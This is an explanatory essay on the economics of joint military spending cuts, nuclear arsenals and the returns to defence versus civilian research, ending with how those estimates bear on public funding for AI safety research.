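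Small cuts are much easier to agree on than large ones. If both rivals cut their spending by 2% a year for five years, each goes from 100 to about 90 and is 9.6 better off. A rival that cheated by staying at 100 would gain only about 0.5 more. When both promise to halve their forces, the gain from cheating is 17.

The model includes only relative strength. Real countries also need forces for tasks such as patrolling a coast, which don't shrink when a rival disarms. A country's security may also depend on a rival that never signed the agreement.

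### The Peace Dividend

In 2021 a group of scientists proposed almost exactly this kind of small, joint cut. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, lists 56 Nobel laureates and the presidents of several academies among the supporters. In the text that Prospect magazine published, they ask all UN member states to negotiate a joint reduction in military spending of 2% a year for five years. Half of the money saved would go to a UN-supervised global fund for pandemics, climate change and extreme poverty, and governments would keep the other half.

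The organisers expected to save $1 trillion by 2030 compared with what the world would have spent if current trends had continued, as the physicist Carlo Rovelli and Matteo Smerlak explain in Scientific American's *A Small Cut in World Military Spending Could Help Fund Climate, Health*. World spending was then about $2 trillion a year. Five annual cuts of 2% would bring it down to $1.81 trillion and save $584 billion compared with a freeze. Spending would otherwise have to grow by only about 1.4% a year for the agreement to save the remaining $416 billion.

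Governments instead raised military spending, which reached $2.9 trillion in 2025. If they adopted the same terms now, they would save about $840 billion over five years compared with a freeze, and about $3 trillion compared with continued growth at the recent rate of 4.7% a year.

Rovelli and Smerlak say that this would come "at zero cost to states". That holds only if every important rival joins and complies, and governments have long doubted that rivals would. SIPRI says a major barrier to past attempts at joint cuts was states' fear that smaller budgets would make them less secure. United Nations talks in the 1980s on principles for reducing military budgets stalled because Western states and the Soviet Union couldn't agree whether verification should come before or after the cuts. Since 1980 the UN has asked governments to report their military spending in a standard form, but reporting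 is voluntary.

Budgets are harder to check than weapons. A government can move spending into secret accounts or pay for arms with oil that never enters the budget. It can also cut spending and keep its army by drafting soldiers and paying them less. The country then loses the work those soldiers would have done, but as Coe and Dalton point out, military budgets leave this loss out. Closer inspection would help, though inspectors who see enough to confirm a cut may also learn things that would help an attacker.

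Treaties limiting things that inspectors can count have a better record. Governments generally kept to the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s in peacetime, but all of them abandoned the limits in the Second World War. Rovelli and Smerlak cite the precedent of the United States and Russia, which have cut their nuclear stockpiles by 90% since the 1980s.

An equal percentage cut would also preserve the current ranking of military budgets. Governments that think their countries have spent too little for decades, as many in Europe now do, would have to stay behind. Russia's budget is growing because of its war against Ukraine, and Ukraine could not accept any cut while the war lasts.

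One per cent of world military spending is about $29 billion a year, which would be a large sum for the organisations that work on catastrophic risks. Under Sinn's treaty, the same share would go to clinical trials, and the table shows some alternatives.

| Use | Cost a year | What $29 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting to climate change in developing countries | $387 billion | 7% |
| Ending hunger by 2030 | $93 billion | 31% |
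| Shulman and Thornley's package for the United States | $40 billion | 72% |
| The illustrative AI agency | $5 billion | Nearly six agencies |
| Minimum standards for every country's human and animal health systems | Up to $3.4 billion | Eight times the cost |
| The IAEA's regular budget | About $0.5 billion | More than 50 times the cost |

Funding the health systems and the AI agency and doubling the IAEA's budget would cost about $9 billion. The other $20 billion would cover about a fifth of the cost of ending hunger.

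### Nuclear forces

The effect of nuclear weapons on the risk of catastrophe matters far more than the money spent on them. The United Nations cites an estimate that nuclear arsenals cost nearly $100 billion in 2023. Suppose a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, with each life valued at $1.5 million as before. The arsenals repay their cost if they lower the yearly chance of that war by 1 in 75,000. If they raise it by the same amount, they do $100 billion of expected harm a year on top of their cost.

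Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in a century works out to about 1 in 2,000 a year. At that level, a relative change of less than 3% in the risk, up or down, is worth as much as the whole nuclear budget, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

Supporters of nuclear deterrence credit it with preventing another war between great powers. Without nuclear weapons there would be no nuclear war, but there might be more wars like the Second World War. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would be about 70 times as deadly as that war. If the yearly risk of such a nuclear war is 1 in 2,000, the weapons save lives on average only if they prevent a war on the scale of the Second World War about once every 28 years. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million people, preventing one such war every 280 years is enough. The first rate is close to that of the two world wars,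 which began 25 years apart, and many people would find the second rate plausible. The argument therefore depends largely on how many people would starve after a nuclear war, which researchers still dispute.

That calculation compares a world with nuclear weapons to a world without them, but no single government can choose between the two. A government that disarmed alone would still face other countries' missiles. Its choices are smaller, and two items in the same budget can have opposite effects. Submarines that would survive a surprise attack give leaders time to check whether an alarm is false, while missiles in known silos put pressure on them to launch before they are sure. Taking missiles off hair-trigger alert might lower the risk more than a new warhead would, and it costs very little. But the number of operational warheads has been rising, according to the United Nations report,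 while the agreements that limited them have weakened.

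## Do defence and civilian research budgets pay back equally?

We can't observe the wars that an army prevented, but we can sometimes observe how military research affects the civilian economy. Military money helped to develop jet engines, radar and the internet. Economists have tried to measure whether government research spending makes a country more productive, and whether the effect differs between military and civilian research. For American civilian research, the best estimate is about $7 of extra output per dollar. For defence research, the estimates range from nothing to a modest gain.

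### Seventy years of American budgets

Governments sometimes raise research budgets to fight a recession and cut them to fight inflation, so simply comparing research spending with later growth would mix up the effects of the research with those of the recession. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens try to separate the two by finding out why each budget changed.

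Fieldhouse and Mertens collected the research money that Congress approved between 1947 and 2019 for five agencies that account for about 90% of federal research spending: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. In 257 cases an agency's research budget rose by at least 5% after inflation or fell by at least 2.5%. For each one, they read presidential budgets, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason. They set aside 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for medical research in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had aims like matching Soviet missiles or reducing deaths from cancer. The sorting relies on judgement, but the results are nearly the same when they use every change.

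They then followed the economy for up to 15 years after each change, measuring productivity (how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital) and research capital (the accumulated value of past research, minus what has become obsolete).

When civilian research budgets rise enough to increase the government's research capital by 1%, productivity barely changes for several years, then climbs to about 0.2% higher by year 15. The number of researchers goes up three to eight years after the budget increase, and the number of valuable patents seven to thirteen years after it. We would expect this order if the research caused the productivity gain.

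Part of the 0.2% comes from better infrastructure. States and cities also build more after these increases, especially schools and universities, and this raises productivity. Without that part, a 1% rise in research capital adds about 0.11% to productivity.

### What a return of 140% means

The government's research capital is worth about 6% of GDP, so a 1% increase in it equals 0.06% of GDP. If that increase raises output by 0.11%, each extra dollar of capital adds roughly $1.80 a year to output. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return on civilian research at 140% to 210% across several versions of the calculation, with a preferred figure of 171%.

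A return of 140% is a yearly rate. A dollar of research capital adds $1.40 to output every year while it lasts, whereas a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4 would mean $1.40 in total. To get from one to the other, we have to allow for research going out of date, at about 16% a year. Suppose the government adds $1 of research capital and maintains it forever:

- It pays $1 now and 16 cents a year afterwards. At a 7% discount rate, the 16 cents a year is worth $2.29 today, so the whole cost is $3.29.
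- At a return of 171%, output is $1.71 higher every year, which is worth $24.43 today.
- $24.43 ÷ $3.29 is a ratio of 7.4.

Returns of 140% and 210% give ratios of 6.1 and 9.1. The Congressional Budget Office calculated a ratio of 7.6 in 2025 with the same discount rate. The discount rate matters less here than for a catastrophe decades away, and lowering it to 3% would raise the ratio from 7.4 to 9.0. The formula assumes that output rises as soon as the research capital is in place. A five-year delay would matter more than the change in rate, lowering the ratio from 7.4 to 5.3.

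The range from 140% to 210% is the spread of best estimates from different versions of the model, so it understates the uncertainty. The 171% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 107% to 222%. Much of that precision comes from the space race. Without NASA's budgets, the estimate is similar, at 160%, but the interval widens to 62% to 401%.

The estimate comes from changes in budgets, so it is closer to a marginal return than an average one. But it averages that return over seventy years, and the next dollar may return less. If a 1% rise in research capital always added 0.11% to output, doubling the capital would roughly halve the return on each further dollar.

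### The estimates for defence research

Fieldhouse and Mertens apply the same method to defence research and find that productivity is higher between about two and eight years after a budget increase, but that the gain then disappears. Their estimates of how much productivity changes when defence-funded research capital rises by 1% range from −0.13% to +0.20%, depending on the version of the analysis.

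Those figures are too imprecise to show that defence research returns nothing. In the version that uses changes in both kinds of budget, the best estimate is −0.07% for defence, with a confidence interval of −0.27% to 0.40%, and 0.10% for civilian research. On this evidence, defence research could be four times as productive as civilian research, or it could do harm. Civilian research also grows after a rise in defence research, by up to 93 cents per dollar, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a later gain.

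### Evidence from industries and firms

Other economists have looked beyond a single country to find more cases. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses data on industries across the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms. The three economists rely on changes in national defence research spending, which mostly follow wars, terrorist attacks and elections, to avoid counting subsidies that governments gave because an industry was already growing or struggling. They predict how much of each change reached each industry from that industry's usual share of the money, which is always larger for aerospace than for textiles.

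They find that when government-funded research in an industry rises by 10%, companies there increase their own research by 5% to 6%. Public money appears to attract private money, although it could have crowded it out, for example if public projects had hired away the same engineers. Companies in the same industry abroad also spend more on research, a benefit that a study of the American economy alone would miss.

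Percentage effects can be misleading about dollar amounts. In their 2020 working paper, Moretti and colleagues calculate that an extra public dollar leads to about $6 of private research at the average values in their data, because companies spend far more on research than the government gives them. In American aerospace, where company spending and government funding are close, $3.0 billion of defence research led to $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar. Among the French firms, the figure was 85 cents per euro.

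More research is a cost until it produces something, so the effect on productivity matters more. The working paper estimates that raising defence research by one percentage point of an industry's output increases the industry's productivity growth from 0.98% to 1.06% a year. Taken literally, a dollar of defence research adds about 8 cents a year to the industry's output, compared with $1.71 for a dollar of civilian research capital. If the 8 cents fades by 16% a year, the benefit-cost ratio at a 7% discount rate is about 0.35. This ratio leaves out gains in other industries. Moretti and colleagues describe the productivity effect as significant but not overwhelming, and they don't compare defence research with other public research.

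The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An 8% return would mean a 1% rise in the government's research capital adds about 0.005% to output. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not detect an effect that small, and it lies well inside their interval for defence.

### Military spending and long-run growth

*The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (Antolin-Diaz and Surico, 2025) uses American data from 1890 to 2015 to trace how GDP changes after news that total military spending will rise. At first, GDP rises by about a dollar for each extra dollar of spending, much as the IMF found for military build-ups around the world. Over 15 years, the cumulative rise is $1.70 to $2 per extra dollar.

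GDP includes military spending, so a multiplier of 1.7 to 2 means that each military dollar adds 70 cents to $1 to civilian output. If that is right, a military build-up comes close to repaying its cost in civilian output, even without counting the security it provides. But the estimate is imprecise. One version has a mean of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 0.66, so a true value of 1 would not be surprising.

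Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute the later gain to research. Ten years after the news, research is the only kind of government spending that is still clearly higher. They find that, among spending increases of the same size, those weighted towards research raise output most and for longest, while extra spending on current purchases has little effect on it.

The long-run effect depends on very large wars. It survives leaving out any one or two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War, but becomes small and statistically insignificant without all three. The paper argues that any one of these wars is enough to produce the effect, but an ordinary peacetime increase in spending might not be. The paper also finds lasting gains from public research that had little to do with wars, but its measure includes the moon landings, so it can't show that military research in particular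 pays off.

### Reasons the results differ

| | Fieldhouse and Mertens | Moretti and colleagues | Antolin-Diaz and Surico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | US economy, 1948–2021 | OECD industries, 1987–2009, and French firms | US economy, 1890–2015 |
| What changes | Research budgets | Government-funded research done by companies | All military spending |
| Time allowed for effects | 15 years | One year for private research | 15 years |
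| Finding for the military money | Could be positive or negative | Modest gain in productivity | Large gain in output, dependent on major wars |

Part of the difference comes from the time span studied. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that private research rises after defence budgets do, by up to 85 cents per dollar after five years, but later drops below where it would otherwise have been. A study that looks one year ahead would capture only the rise. Their data also begin after the Second World War, and they think wartime research may have contributed to the fast growth of the 1950s.

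Defence research may spread slowly because much of it is secret and because it is a different kind of work from civilian research. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar in defence research budgets goes to development, which turns existing knowledge into a product such as a missile, while up to 32 cents of each extra dollar in civilian budgets goes to basic research, whose results other scientists can use for many purposes. Both explanations are plausible, but none of the three studies tests them directly.

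The industry results may also reflect some civilian research. The newsletter writer mattsclancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that countries which spend more on defence research also tend to spend more on other research, and that Moretti and colleagues can't fully separate the two. If their results do include gains from civilian research, the true return on defence research is lower than they estimate, and closer to what Fieldhouse and Mertens found.

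### Benefits that productivity leaves out

Governments buy defence research for security, and a weapon that deters an attack adds nothing to productivity. If a dollar of defence research has a ratio of only 0.35 from its effect on industry, it still breaks even if it also brings 65 cents' worth of security. But if the same dollar could have gone to civilian research with a ratio of 7.4, the security has to be worth about $7 to match it. This comparison holds only for small transfers, because the return on civilian research would fall if the government moved a large part of the defence research budget into it.

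The civilian figure is incomplete too. The National Institutes of Health exist to make people healthier, but a cancer patient who lives ten years longer in retirement hardly affects business productivity. At the values American agencies put on a life, the health gains could be worth more than the extra output.

The benefits of AI safety research are hard to measure for the same reason as those of defence research, because its main purpose is to prevent harm. Research that makes AI systems more reliable might raise productivity, since businesses would use them for more tasks, but productivity figures would not include the benefit of preventing a disaster.

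### Applying this to AI safety research

Nobody could repeat Fieldhouse and Mertens's study for AI safety today. They had seventy years of budgets and a measure of what the research was supposed to improve, whereas AI safety research has had substantial funding for only a few years and there is no yearly measure of the risk. Even if one existed, it would tend to rise along with spending, because governments raise safety budgets when they become alarmed. A careless analyst could then conclude that the research had increased the risk.

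Safety research may be as slow to have an effect as civilian research, which took eight to fifteen years to clearly affect productivity. If the delay were eight years and the danger arrived in ten, as in Jones's main case, only money spent in the first two years would help, so a government that expected this would spend early. AI research moves faster than most postwar science, so the true delay is probably shorter, but money for training new researchers would still take years to have an effect.

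It is harder to say whether public money for safety would attract private money. The 5% to 6% found by Moretti and colleagues covers all of an industry's research, so in AI it could mean that companies add their own safety work, or that they hire people trained on safety grants to work on more capable models. The second would raise measured productivity and might also raise the risk.

The civilian ratio of 7.4 is a useful standard for AI safety research to beat. Using Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, their $10 billion of AI safety spending would match that ratio if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 8,700. It would break even with a reduction of 1 in 65,000.

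Jones's and Gan's recent models give very different returns on AI safety spending. The same $10 billion has a benefit-cost ratio of about 0.08 on Jones's 2025 baseline and above 20 on Gan's 2026 estimates. The return on civilian research lies between the two, and neither economist had data on what safety spending achieves, so these models can't settle whether the next public dollar would do more good in AI safety or in civilian research.
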